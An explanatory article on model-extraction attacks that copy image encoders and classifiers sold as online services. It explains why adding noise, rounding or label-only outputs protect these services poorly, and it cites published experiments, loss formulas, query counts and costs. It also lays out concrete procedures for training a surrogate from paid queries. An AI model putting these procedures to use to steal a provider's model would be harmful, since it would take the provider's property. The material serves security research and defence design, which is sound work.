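# Why noise and rounding fail to protect encoder-as-a-service outputs

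## What does an encoder service return, and how is it copied?

An encoder is a machine-learning model that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a vector, which is a fixed-length, ordered list of numbers. This vector is the input's embedding, though research papers also call it a "representation" or "feature vector". Inputs with similar content get similar embeddings, so a small program that could do little with raw pixels can use embeddings for tasks such as sorting pictures into categories or finding the nearest match in a catalogue.

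Some companies sell "encoder as a service", in which the model stays on the provider's machines, customers send in inputs, and the provider charges for each embedding it returns. Anyone who collects enough of these embeddings can train a second model to imitate the first. To prevent this, a provider might add noise to the embeddings or round them before returning them. But paying customers receive the same altered embeddings, and changes large enough to spoil the copy usually spoil the customers' results too.

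### Training an encoder without labels

Encoders of this kind are trained by self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data and takes its training signal from structure already in that data. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) gives examples such as predicting the rotation of an image or filling in a masked word in a sentence. A model that learns to do these tasks well develops internal representations that are useful for many other tasks.

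Contrastive learning is a common method for training image encoders, and SimCLR is a widely used version of it. The trainer takes a batch of images and makes two randomly distorted versions of each by cropping, flipping, shifting the colours or converting to grey. Two versions of the same original form a positive pair, and versions of different originals form negative pairs. The encoder turns each version into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps each embedding to a vector that the trainer uses to compute the loss. The loss is low when the two vectors from a positive pair point in nearly the same direction and those from other images in the batch point elsewhere. The trainer repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, then usually discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

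An encoder trained this way gives almost the same embedding to a picture and to a mildly distorted version of it. The encoder is useful to customers because of this consistency, which an attacker can also exploit.

Training CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, took 432 hours on 592 GPUs and used 400 million image-text pairs, according to *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the main source for the attack described below. Few customers could afford to repeat that, so they pay for access, and a cheap copy would be worth having.

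### From one image to a prediction

Suppose a customer building software to recognise traffic signs sends the service a photograph of a stop sign. The encoder computes the photograph's embedding, perhaps 512 numbers for a small model or 2,048 for the larger ResNet-50 design common in vision research, and the service returns only those numbers. A classifier service would instead return a label, such as "stop sign", or a short list of confidence scores.

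The customer supplies the labels herself. She sends in a few thousand photographs of signs whose type she already knows, keeps the embeddings, and trains a small model, called the downstream classifier, to predict the type from the embedding. In the notation of *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024), if $f$ is the encoder and $h$ the downstream classifier, the finished product computes $h(f(x))$ for each new photograph $x$, with nearly all the computation happening in $f$. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used a network with only two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 neurons, for $h$, and Dziedzic and colleagues used a single linear layer.

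A customer like this, who uses the embeddings for her own task, is an honest user. The provider does not know her task, and another customer may send the same service photographs of shoes or house numbers, so the embedding has to stay useful for tasks the provider cannot list in advance.

### Training the copy

The attacker begins as an ordinary customer too. Liu and colleagues assumed by default an attacker who knows neither the encoder's architecture nor the kind of data behind it, and who does not need to know the training algorithm. The procedure is short:

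1. Collect some unlabelled inputs, for example a few thousand images from a public dataset.
2. Send each one to the service once, and save the embedding that comes back.
3. Train a new network to produce the saved embedding whenever it receives the matching input.

The new network is the surrogate encoder. Write $f_s$ for it, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the attacker's inputs, and $v_i$ for the embedding the service returned for $x_i$. The simplest thing to minimise is the squared error:

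$$L(f_s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_s(x_i) - v_i \rVert^2$$

The surrogate's training loss is the squared distance between its vector and the service's vector, averaged over all inputs. Minimizing this loss is ordinary regression with the service's embeddings as targets. Each query supplies hundreds or thousands of target numbers.

Attackers also use contrastive losses, which pull the surrogate's vector for an image towards the service's vector for that image and push it away from the vectors for other images. The choice of loss can matter a good deal. When Dziedzic and colleagues copied a small encoder with 9,000 queries, the effect depended on the task. Downstream accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, was 79.0% with the original, 75.5% with a squared-error copy and 76.9% with the best of their contrastive copies that needed no labels. (The queries came from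 CIFAR10's own test images, which probably inflates the accuracy of all the copies on that task.) On photographs of house numbers, the squared-error copy reached 58.8%, against 67.3% and 69.6% for two contrastive copies. With 200,000 queries to a larger encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the squared-error copy reached 56.1% on CIFAR10 and a contrastive copy 79.0%, compared with 90.33% for the original.

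Liu and colleagues kept the direct comparison of vectors, though with plain distance where the formula above has squared distance, and added a second term that exploits the encoder's indifference to small distortions:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_s(x_i) - v_i \rVert \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_s(A(x_i)) - v_i \rVert$$

Here $A(x_i)$ is a randomly distorted version of the image, generated anew in each pass through the data, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term (20 by default). The attacker never sends the distorted image to the service. The original encoder would return nearly the same vector for both versions, so the attacker can use the saved $v_i$ as the target for both and get as many training examples as they want from one paid query.

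Liu and colleagues used 2,500 queries to attack an encoder trained on CIFAR10, then tested each copy on traffic signs. The copy's downstream classifier scored 51.50% without the second term and 79.17% with it, compared with 80.67% for the original encoder. Querying the encoder for the true embedding of every distorted image took 252,500 queries and gave 79.11%, so the shortcut saved 250,000 queries without lowering the score.

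### Two accuracies

Those percentages mix two measurements that the rest of the argument must keep separate. User accuracy is the share of test inputs that a downstream classifier labels correctly when it is built on the embeddings the service returns. Copy accuracy is the same share for a classifier built on the surrogate encoder. Liu and colleagues call these "target accuracy" (TA) and "stolen accuracy" (SA). If the provider alters its embeddings, the honest user both trains and tests her classifier on altered vectors, so user accuracy includes the damage from both steps.

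A defence succeeds only if it lowers copy accuracy much more than user accuracy. Low copy accuracy alone is not enough, because a service that returned only zeros would be impossible to copy but useless to customers. If both accuracies fall from about 80% to 50%, the provider has made its product worse, and the attacker's copy is still as good as the service customers pay for.

A defence can work without reducing the copy's accuracy to zero. Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who sent no queries and instead ran SimCLR on the same 2,500 images. The resulting encoder scored 71.40% on traffic signs, so stealing improved accuracy on this task by about eight percentage points. A defence that lowered the copy to 71% while keeping honest users' accuracy near 80% would have removed most of the reason to steal.

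The accuracy of a copy is also an imperfect measure of how much has leaked. On a dataset of house numbers, the copy of the CIFAR10 encoder reached 77.04% accuracy, compared with 59.63% for the original. Liu and colleagues suspect that the attacker's own images, which came from ImageNet, resembled the house numbers more than the original training images did. A copy can get some of its accuracy from the attacker's images, and the service can't prevent that by changing the embeddings.

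### The Clarifai test

Most of these experiments attacked encoders that the researchers had trained themselves or downloaded. Liu and colleagues also attacked one that was on sale. Clarifai, a company offering image recognition over the internet, charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries for its General Embedding encoder and did not disclose its architecture, training data or training method. The researchers sent it 5,000 images drawn at random from STL10, a public collection, for $16. Training the surrogate then took about a tenth of an hour on one GPU. They compared original and copy on four labelled tasks:

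| Task | User accuracy | Copy accuracy | Copy relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.39% | 97.04% | 100% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 89.57% | 88.15% | 98% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 67.21% | 68.42% | 102% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 61.00% | 58.16% | 95% |

Using Clarifai's service honestly for the same four tasks cost $931.60, because the four datasets contain 291,128 training and test images and each image needs one query at the standard price. The attacker paid the same rate but needed far fewer embeddings, and had nothing more to pay after copying the encoder.

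It is less clear how far this carries over to harder tasks. Digits and clothing are easy benchmarks, on which even a mediocre encoder can do well. When Dziedzic and colleagues copied their ImageNet encoder with 250,000 queries, the copy scored 90.2% on clothing, close to the original's 91.9%. On CIFAR100, which has 100 kinds of object, it scored 57.0% against the original's 71.45%. I think the 95 to 102% fairly describes what $16 bought on these four tasks, but is weak evidence about harder ones.

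The Clarifai result dates from 2022, and the service has probably closed since. It was still running in March 2026, when Pingoru's *General Model Outage* (2026) listed the general embedding model as restored. In May, Nebius (2026), an AI cloud company, announced that it was taking on Clarifai's core team and licensing its technology for running models. According to Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026), the deal excluded the firm's older computer-vision models. Later that month, Raidová (2026) reported in *Top Clarifai Alternatives in 2026* that all Clarifai services would end on 17 July. That date may be unreliable, because she works for a competitor that was trying to win Clarifai's customers, and her statement that Nebius was acquiring the models conflicts with Clarifai's account. Other firms also sell encoder access. *BESA* (2025), a later paper on encoder stealing, lists OpenAI, Google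 and Meta.

### Altering the vectors

In the attacks above, the researchers trained their copies on unmodified embeddings. To defend against copying, a provider can apply a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to an embedding before the service returns it. With noise, the provider adds a random number to each value in the vector. The noise usually has zero mean, so it averages out to about zero over many draws. Rounding, or quantization, stores each value with fewer digits or bits, so 0.0123 might become 0.01. Top-k keeps the $k$ values that are largest in absolute size and sets the others to zero. Liu and colleagues took rounding and top-k from earlier work on protecting the confidence scores that classifier services return.

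## Why does returning only labels help a classifier service?

Classifier services can stop returning scores, an option that is simpler than rounding or top-k and that encoder services lack. A classifier computes a score for every class, but a customer who wants to know what is in a picture needs only the name of the highest-scoring class. If the provider returns only that name, the customer still has what she needs, while an attacker has much less to train on.

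### What a classifier can return

A classifier for ten kinds of traffic sign ends with ten raw numbers $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, one for each kind, called logits. The softmax function converts them into confidence scores:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The scores are positive and add up to one. Papers often call them "posteriors". The label is the class with the highest score.

For a photograph of a stop sign, the scores might be 0.91 for "stop", 0.06 for "no entry" and tiny amounts for the other eight. The provider can return all ten scores, the top two or three, rounded scores, or just the word "stop", which is called label-only output.

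A customer who sorts photographs by sign type would pick the largest score and ignore the rest. If the provider does this before replying, she gets the same label for every photograph and loses no accuracy. The provider therefore doesn't have to guess how much change she will tolerate.

Other customers do use the scores. A maker of driving software may want to ignore any sign recognised with less than 80% confidence, which it can't do with only a label. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a service that returns less must still be useful to honest applications. At the time, most of the commercial services they looked at returned confidence scores wherever the model produced them. BigML gave five decimal places and Amazon sixteen significant digits.

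### Why scores make copying cheap

The simplest classifier that Tramèr and colleagues copied was logistic regression, which chooses between two classes. It multiplies each of $d$ input features by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

Anyone who sees $p$ can undo the last step:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

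Each answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitably chosen queries are enough to find them all.

For example, an attacker sends the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) to a hypothetical service with two features, and the service returns 0.2689, 0.7311 and 0.8808. The left-hand side of the equation is then −1, 1 and 2 respectively. So $\beta$ is −1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 3, and the attacker has copied the model exactly with three queries.

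If the service had returned only labels, the attacker would have seen "no", "yes" and "yes". Infinitely many models give those three answers. To narrow them down, he has to find the boundary where the label changes. He can query the midpoint between (0, 0) and (1, 0), keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. Ten such queries locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the original distance, and ten more do the same between (0, 0) and (0, 1). The two crossings determine the boundary, so he needs about twenty queries instead of three. Even then, he knows the weights only up to a common factor, because doubling all three numbers doesn't change any label.

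An attacker can also train a rough copy on the labels collected so far, find inputs about which the copy is least certain, query those, and train again. Tramèr and colleagues call this adaptive retraining. It worked best on the simpler models, while on neural networks it did little better than random queries. The table gives averages over their test datasets, using adaptive retraining for the first two label-only results:

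| Classifier | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Test inputs on which the label-only copy agreed with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.16% |

A boundary search like the one above took about 2,050 queries on the two-class models, fifty times as many as the attack with scores.

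Whether these multiples protect a service depends on its price per prediction and the size of its model. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so 26,000 labels cost $2.60, which is a hundred times the cost with scores but still trivial. The label-only attack on neural networks used 100 queries per parameter, on models with only about a thousand parameters. At the same rate, a network with a million parameters would need 100 million queries, or $10,000. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attacker with a much larger budget would be better off than a customer who paid for predictions.

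That estimate assumes an attacker who wants a near-perfect match. Someone who only wants a useful classifier can stop much earlier.

### Rounded and partial scores

Rounding scores still gives customers some indication of confidence, but it can leave the model's weights easy to recover. In the made-up example, rounding to two decimals gives 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. Solving the same equations with these scores yields weights of 1.99 and 2.99 and a constant of −0.99, all within 1% of the true values. Rounding hinders recovery more when a score is close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.9996 becomes 1.00, and the equation then has no finite solution.

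The experiments by Tramèr and colleagues are consistent with this. On logistic regression with several classes, rounding the scores to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but the copies were still far better than those made from labels alone.

Rounding protected decision trees better. These models classify an input by a series of questions about its features. The attack on trees used the exact score to identify which branch an input had reached, so it could not distinguish branches whose scores became identical after rounding. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but on two trees the attack kept working until scores were rounded to two decimals.

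Those were small models. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tested the same defences on image classifiers with a cruder attack. Like the attacks on encoders, it trains a new network to imitate the service's answers without trying to recover the original's weights. The target recognised 256 kinds of object, and the attacker queried it with photographs from ImageNet. When the service returned full scores, the copy reached 75.4% accuracy after 60,000 queries, compared with 78.8% for the original.

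The researchers then reduced what the service returned, with budgets of up to 40,000 queries:

| Output returned | Accuracy of the copy, relative to a copy trained on full scores |
|---|---|
| All scores, two decimals | 99% |
| Top five scores | 96% |
| Top two scores | 91% |
| Label only | 76–84% |

Returning only labels hinders stealing more than Orekondy and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They concluded that reducing the information in the answers has minimal impact on stealing, which is fair for rounding and for returning five scores. But they also report that the range in the last row holds at any budget. Applying that range to the 75.4% copy gives an accuracy of about 57 to 63%, while honest users who want labels still get the original's 78.8%. The gap between original and copy grows from about 3 points to between 15 and 22.

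Most of the protection comes from the last step, withholding the scores entirely, and returning even the two highest scores loses much of it. A provider therefore can't round or truncate the scores to give a rough idea of confidence and still keep most of the protection. Some defences instead distort the scores without changing which class ranks first.

### How much one answer can hold

We can compare these outputs by counting bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and an answer with $M$ possible values can carry at most $\log_2 M$ bits. A label from ten classes carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. An embedding of 2,048 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, can carry up to $2{,}048 \times 32 = 65{,}536$ bits.

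| Output for one query | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|
| Label, 10 classes | 3.3 |
| Label, 1,000 classes | 10 |
| 10 scores, two decimals each | 67 |
| 1,000 scores, 32 bits each | 32,000 |
| Embedding of 2,048 values, signs only | 2,048 |
| Embedding of 2,048 values, 32 bits each | 65,536 |

Nine thousand labels from a ten-class service hold at most about 29,900 bits, less than half the maximum for one such embedding. Even an embedding that keeps only the sign of each number can hold about 600 times as much information as one ten-class label.

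Differences like these led Dziedzic and colleagues to suspect that encoders would be easier to copy than classifiers. The table also suggests that a model's type matters less than what it returns. A classifier that returns 1,000 full scores has about half the encoder's ceiling.

These figures are upper limits, however, and an attacker may get far less usable information. If a service labels 90% of an attacker's photographs "car" and divides the rest evenly among nine other classes, the average label carries about 0.8 bits instead of the maximum 3.3. An embedding can also carry less than its maximum if an attacker who knows some of its values can partly predict the others.

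The later digits of a number may also add bits without helping an attacker train a copy. In the 2016 rounding tests, attackers did as well with four decimals as with full precision. A provider who cut an embedding from 65,536 bits to 10,000 would therefore not necessarily make the encoder harder to copy.

Bit counts show how little a label can reveal, but they don't predict how much better a copy trained on embeddings will be than one trained on labels. Measuring that difference requires training both copies.

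### Labels against embeddings in experiments

Dziedzic and colleagues started with a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10 and made a classifier from it by training a final layer to sort images into the ten CIFAR10 classes. They then copied the encoder using its embeddings and the classifier using its outputs, and tested both copies on three tasks. For the figures below, they removed the classifier copy's last layer and trained a new one for each task, as they did with the encoder copy.

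| Task | Original encoder | Copy trained on embeddings | Copy trained on classifier outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 79.0% | 75.5% | 66.9% |
| Photographs (STL10) | 67.9% | 64.6% | 56.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 65.1% | 69.6% | 38.1% |

The attacker may have seen more than labels. The paper's text describes the classifier copy as stolen "with labels", but the results caption lists "labels, posteriors, or logits". If the attacker used posteriors or logits, a label-only attack might have done worse than the results in the last column.

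The attacker who copied the classifier had learned from answers about aeroplanes, cats, trucks and seven other classes, so his copy was predictably poor at reading house numbers. A provider selling a CIFAR10 classifier has no digit-reading product to protect, so the relevant gap for it is the 8.6 points on CIFAR10. The 31.5-point gap on house numbers matters to an encoder service because it shows that embeddings also pass on abilities that the classifier's answers don't reveal.

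Sha, He and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison in *Can't Steal?* and stated that the classifier returned predicted labels. They measured agreement, the share of test images on which the copy and the original make the same prediction. The original was again trained on CIFAR10 with SimCLR, and they varied the images the attacker sent.

When the attacker queried with CIFAR10, the copy trained on embeddings reached an agreement of 0.785 and the copy trained on labels reached 0.712. With photographs of house numbers as queries, the figures were 0.507 and 0.192. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would give about 0.1, so the copy learned very little from the labels returned for the house-number photographs.

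This is probably because the classifier has no suitable class for a house number. It must assign the picture to one of its ten classes, such as ship or frog, and the label shows only which of them scored highest. The embedding of the same picture still contains hundreds of numbers describing how the encoder responded to it. Sha and colleagues also point to the richer information in embeddings.

Real attackers probably fall somewhere between these two cases. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, attackers typically have little or no access to the original training data, so the CIFAR10 comparison overstates how well they would do. But an attacker trying to copy an object classifier would not choose to query it with house numbers. The *Knockoff Nets* attacks worked about equally well with two large, varied photograph collections, and such collections are free to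 download.

STL10 is closer to what an attacker might use because it contains ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles. With STL10 queries, the copy of the classifier reached 0.359 accuracy and the copy of the encoder reached 0.500. The classifier returned all ten of its scores in that test, so even full scores were less useful for copying than embeddings.

The comparison used a basic attack on both labels and embeddings. The embedding attack minimised the squared error. Sha and colleagues then developed a contrastive method that added another 0.055 to the agreement when the attacker had CIFAR10 images. Better attacks on labels also exist, so the exact size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

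### What labels still give away

Returning only labels makes copying slower and the copy worse, but it can't stop copying, because the service has to return the labels customers pay for. An attacker who sends 40,000 photographs gets back 40,000 labelled training examples without hiring human annotators. Orekondy and colleagues put the going rate for image recognition at $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, so the labels would cost $40 to $80.

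Support-vector machines, an older type of classifier, return only a class, without a confidence score. Tramèr and colleagues still copied a set of them with over 99% agreement, using 2,050 queries on average.

Attackers have also adapted to services that return labels without probabilities. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) cites attacks designed for these "hard labels". Researchers more commonly assume that the attacker sees probabilities, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes collecting them as part of the standard setting. Success rates from such experiments will tend to overstate what an attacker could get from a label-only service. However, the label-only measurements above date from 2016 to 2022, so a current attacker may need fewer queries than they suggest.

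### Why an encoder has no equivalent

Returning only labels works as a defence because the provider knows in advance which part of the output the customer will use. The classes are fixed and every customer who wants a label applies the same rule to the scores, so the provider can apply that rule for them.

With an encoder, each customer brings her own rule. If her downstream classifier is a single linear layer, it computes a score for each of her classes by multiplying every value $v_i$ in the embedding by a weight and adding up the results:

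$$s_c = \sum_{i} w_{c,i}\, v_i + b_c$$

The provider never sees the weights $w_{c,i}$, which differ between customers' tasks. The largest value in an embedding is also no more "the answer" than any other, so the provider can't return just that value and drop the rest.

The provider also can't find a short summary that would satisfy every customer. Suppose 2,048 customers each need one weighted sum of the embedding's 2,048 values, and no one's sum can be worked out from the others. Together, the sums form 2,048 independent linear equations whose only solution is the embedding, so an output that gave every customer their exact sum would have to contain the whole embedding. Real customers can tolerate some error and their tasks overlap, so the provider can round the embedding somewhat. But it has to guess how much rounding they can tolerate, which a classifier service returning only labels doesn't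 have to do.

A provider can avoid the problem by training the downstream classifier on its own machines, using labelled photographs that the customer uploads, and then returning only labels such as "stop" or "no entry". The attacker then has to target a classifier made of an encoder and a linear layer, like the one Sha and colleagues copied using its labels.

Returning only labels also has substantial drawbacks for the provider. It has to train, store and run a separate classifier for every task instead of running one encoder for everyone. Customers have to share their labels, which some will be unable or unwilling to do. A customer who has embeddings can also save them and use them for a new task later without sending the photographs again, or compare them to find similar pictures. She can't do either with only a label such as "stop" or "no entry". The service would therefore suit customers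 with a fixed list of categories but lose many of those who chose an encoder because it left the task open.

Even if the provider hosted the tasks, an attacker could still extract information about a photograph by creating tasks of his own. If the provider let him set up 2,048 different two-class tasks, he could send one photograph through all of them and collect up to 2,048 bits about it, as many as the signs of the embedding could hold. To prevent this, the provider would have to limit the number of tasks per account or charge for each prediction separately, which would make each photograph 2,048 times as expensive to exploit.

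## Why can random noise hurt honest users more than an attacker?

An encoder provider can't reduce its output to a label, but it can add random noise to every embedding. The attacker and the honest user receive equally noisy vectors but use them differently. The attacker trains his surrogate encoder with them as targets, and random errors in targets tend to cancel over many training examples. The honest user feeds them into her downstream classifier as inputs, where random errors weaken the relation the classifier can learn, and each new photograph she sends comes back with a new error.

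In its pure form, this argument predicts that noise makes the encoder's outputs less useful to honest users without degrading the attacker's copy of the encoder. It rests on two short derivations and several conditions, some of which real services and attackers don't meet.

### Noise in the targets

Let $v$ be the clean embedding of an input $x$, and suppose the service returns $v + n$, where $n$ is zero-mean noise that doesn't depend on $x$. The attacker minimises the squared distance between the surrogate's output $f_s(x)$ and the returned vector. Multiplying out gives:

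$$\lVert f_s(x) - (v+n) \rVert^2 = \lVert f_s(x) - v \rVert^2 - 2\,(f_s(x)-v)\cdot n + \lVert n \rVert^2$$

Now average over all the noise the service might have added. For any given surrogate, $f_s(x) - v$ stays the same whatever the noise, and $n$ averages to zero, so the middle term vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_s(x) - (v+n) \rVert^2 = \lVert f_s(x) - v \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert n \rVert^2$$

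The last term is the same for every surrogate, so the surrogate that fits the noisy embeddings best on average also fits the clean embeddings best. The noise raises the attacker's training loss, but with enough data he ends up with the same copy he would get without noise.

Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018), in *Noise2Noise*, used this principle to restore damaged images. They compare it to estimating a room's temperature from unreliable readings. The mean of the readings has the smallest average squared deviation from them, so with enough readings the errors average out, provided the readings are right on average. They trained one network to turn noisy photographs into clean ones and another to turn them into other noisy versions of the same pictures. On three standard test collections, the networks averaged 31.63 and 31.61 decibels respectively, where a higher score means the output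 is closer to the clean picture. The second network's training loss did not fall, because no network can predict the noise, but the network still learned to remove it.

An encoder thief has the advantage of clean inputs, his own photographs, whereas these networks were trained with noise in both their inputs and their targets. But he has fewer numbers to average over per image. Lehtinen and colleagues attribute their fast training partly to averaging over the 65,536 pixels in each training image, while one embedding supplies only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers.

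### Noise in the inputs

For the honest user, take the simplest possible task, which is to predict a number $y$ from one value $v$ of the embedding. Suppose that $y = \beta v$ exactly and that $v$ varies from photograph to photograph with variance $\sigma_v^2$. The user receives $w = v + n$, where the noise has variance $\sigma_n^2$. The best-fitting line has a slope equal to the covariance of $w$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $w$:

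$$\text{slope} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,y)}{\operatorname{Var}(w)} = \beta\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

The noise is unrelated to $y$, so it adds nothing to the covariance, but it increases the variance in the denominator. Statisticians call the resulting shrinkage regression dilution. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on measurement error in health research, gives the same formula under the assumption that errors are normally distributed with zero mean and constant variance, and are independent of one another and of the true value.

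If the noise in the inputs has the same variance as the signal, the fitted slope is half its true value. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) notes that this shrinkage remains even with infinitely many training samples, while errors in $y$ only add scatter that averages out.

The smaller slope isn't itself the user's loss. It is the best slope for noisy inputs, since an unusually large $w$ probably owes some of its size to noise. Her loss is the prediction error that remains after she has chosen the best slope, which has variance

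$$\beta^2\sigma_v^2\,\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

With clean embeddings this would be zero. When signal and noise have equal variance, it is half of all the variation in $y$.

Downstream classifiers use many values at once. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) extends the calculation to several independent inputs of equal strength and finds the same shrinkage however many there are. If the inputs are correlated, as the values of an embedding may be, noise can shrink an estimated relationship, exaggerate it or leave it unchanged, as *Random measurement error* shows with examples from heart-disease research.

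Most downstream tasks also involve choosing a class instead of predicting a number. For logistic regression, the shrinkage factor is only approximate, and *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* limits the approximation to modest effects or small errors. The formula explains why more training data can't undo the harm from noisy inputs, but a provider can't use it to calculate how many points of accuracy users will lose from a given amount of noise.

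### One coordinate as input and as target

Suppose one value of the embedding is +1 for every stop sign and −1 for every no-entry sign, and the two signs are equally common. The service adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The honest user calls a photograph a stop sign if the value she receives is positive. With clean embeddings she would never be wrong, but the noise shifts the value by more than 1 in the wrong direction on 16% of queries, and she misclassifies those photographs. Even a million labelled photographs wouldn't improve her accuracy, because zero is already the best cut-off and she can't use them to predict the noise in the next photograph's value. No one who sees this value only once, with no other information, can do better than 84%.

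The attacker sends 100 different photographs of stop signs. Each comes back as +1 plus its own noise, and the average of the 100 values has noise with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. He doesn't have to know that they are stop signs or calculate the average himself. If his network gives similar outputs for similar photographs, the output that minimises the squared error over all 100 is the mean of the returned values. After training, he runs the network on his own computer without added noise. His copy can tell the two signs apart almost perfectly, which makes it more accurate than the service he copied.

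A provider who wants to stop this has to add far more noise than the user can bear:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Queries the user gets wrong | Noise left in the attacker's average of 100 | Chance that the attacker's average has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.05 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.1 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.2 | below 0.0001% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.5 | 2.3% |
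| 10 | 46% | 1.0 | 16% |

By the last row, the user does little better than chance, but the attacker's average still has the right sign 84% of the time.

The example makes the attacker's task easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes that all 100 photographs have exactly the same clean value and that his network treats them alike. Real photographs of stop signs differ in lighting, angle and background, so their embeddings differ too, and the network has to learn those differences from the same noisy data.

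### Repeated queries

An attacker can avoid the problem of varied photographs by sending the same photograph 100 times, provided the service adds new noise each time, but this multiplies the cost by 100. The 5,000 queries used to copy Clarifai's encoder would have cost $1,600 instead of $16.

Spending the money on new photographs is probably better. Lehtinen and colleagues tested a similar choice with 2,000 noisy pictures in total. A network trained on 1,000 scenes with two noisy pictures of each did better than one trained on 100 scenes with twenty of each.

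For classifiers, there is a formal result about repetition. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, considered a service that returns labels and sometimes deliberately gives the wrong one. Their attacker repeats every query and keeps the most frequent answer. If an attack needs $q$ queries when all answers are correct, and no input gets a wrong answer with probability above $\rho$, the number of queries that suffices is

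$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the original attack's permitted chance of failure, and the new attack's chance of failure is at most $2\delta$. With $q = 900$ and $\delta = 5\%$, about 110,000 queries are enough if the service gives wrong answers 10% of the time. They would cost $11 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query.

That guarantee is for a crude method, and better attacks need fewer queries. In one experiment, Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a linear classifier with 64 input features almost exactly. This took 900 queries, or $0.09, when the answers were correct. When the service flipped 40% of its labels at random, an algorithm designed for noisy answers took 36,546 queries, or $3.65. That much noise would drive away most of the service's customers, but it raised the attacker's cost by only $3.56.

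The theorem has three assumptions that matter here:

- The service returns class labels, and the proof covers the case of two classes.
- The error is drawn afresh each time the attacker repeats a query.
- Every input gets the right answer more than half the time.

Embeddings fail the first condition because they are real-valued. Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that extending the theorem to real-valued outputs "does not seem straightforward". They add that methods for learning real-valued functions naturally tolerate noise and don't need repeated queries. So the theorem doesn't cover encoders, and the squared-error derivation above is the better guide.

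### Fixing the noise for each input

A provider can prevent an attacker from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by making the noise depend on the input. For example, it can seed its random-number generator with a secret key combined with the photograph's exact pixel values. The same photograph then always gets the same noise, so sending it 100 times reveals no more than sending it once. The theorem no longer applies, because the errors on repeated queries are identical.

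The attacker can still average over similar photographs, because changing one pixel barely moves the clean embedding but produces completely new noise. He may not need to change any pixels, since in the example he sent 100 different photographs of stop signs, once each. But honest users can no longer repeat an important query to get a cleaner answer.

A second attack by Chandrasekaran and colleagues shows how averaging over different inputs can work. It targeted a defence that picks a slightly different linear classifier for each query. Inputs far from the boundary between classes nearly always get the right label, but the labels of inputs very close to it are almost random. This randomness breaks the theorem's third assumption, and it defeated algorithms that concentrate their queries near the boundary.

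The successful attack sends random inputs instead. It multiplies each input by its returned label, +1 or −1, and averages the results. Errors to either side of the true direction cancel, while the part along that direction remains because each label is right at least half the time. A rough copy took up to 10,000 queries, which cost $1, and a copy a hundred times more precise took about 10 million, which cost $1,000. The attack doesn't need to repeat inputs, so using the same noise each time an input is repeated would not have stopped it.

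The provider could go further and give similar photographs similar noise. Averaging removes less noise when the errors are correlated. If every pair of the 100 noise values in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 0.1. But noise that similar photographs share is partly a fixed distortion of the encoder. The surrogate may learn to reproduce this distortion, and the honest user may partly adapt to it because she meets it both in training and in use.

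### Where the argument weakens

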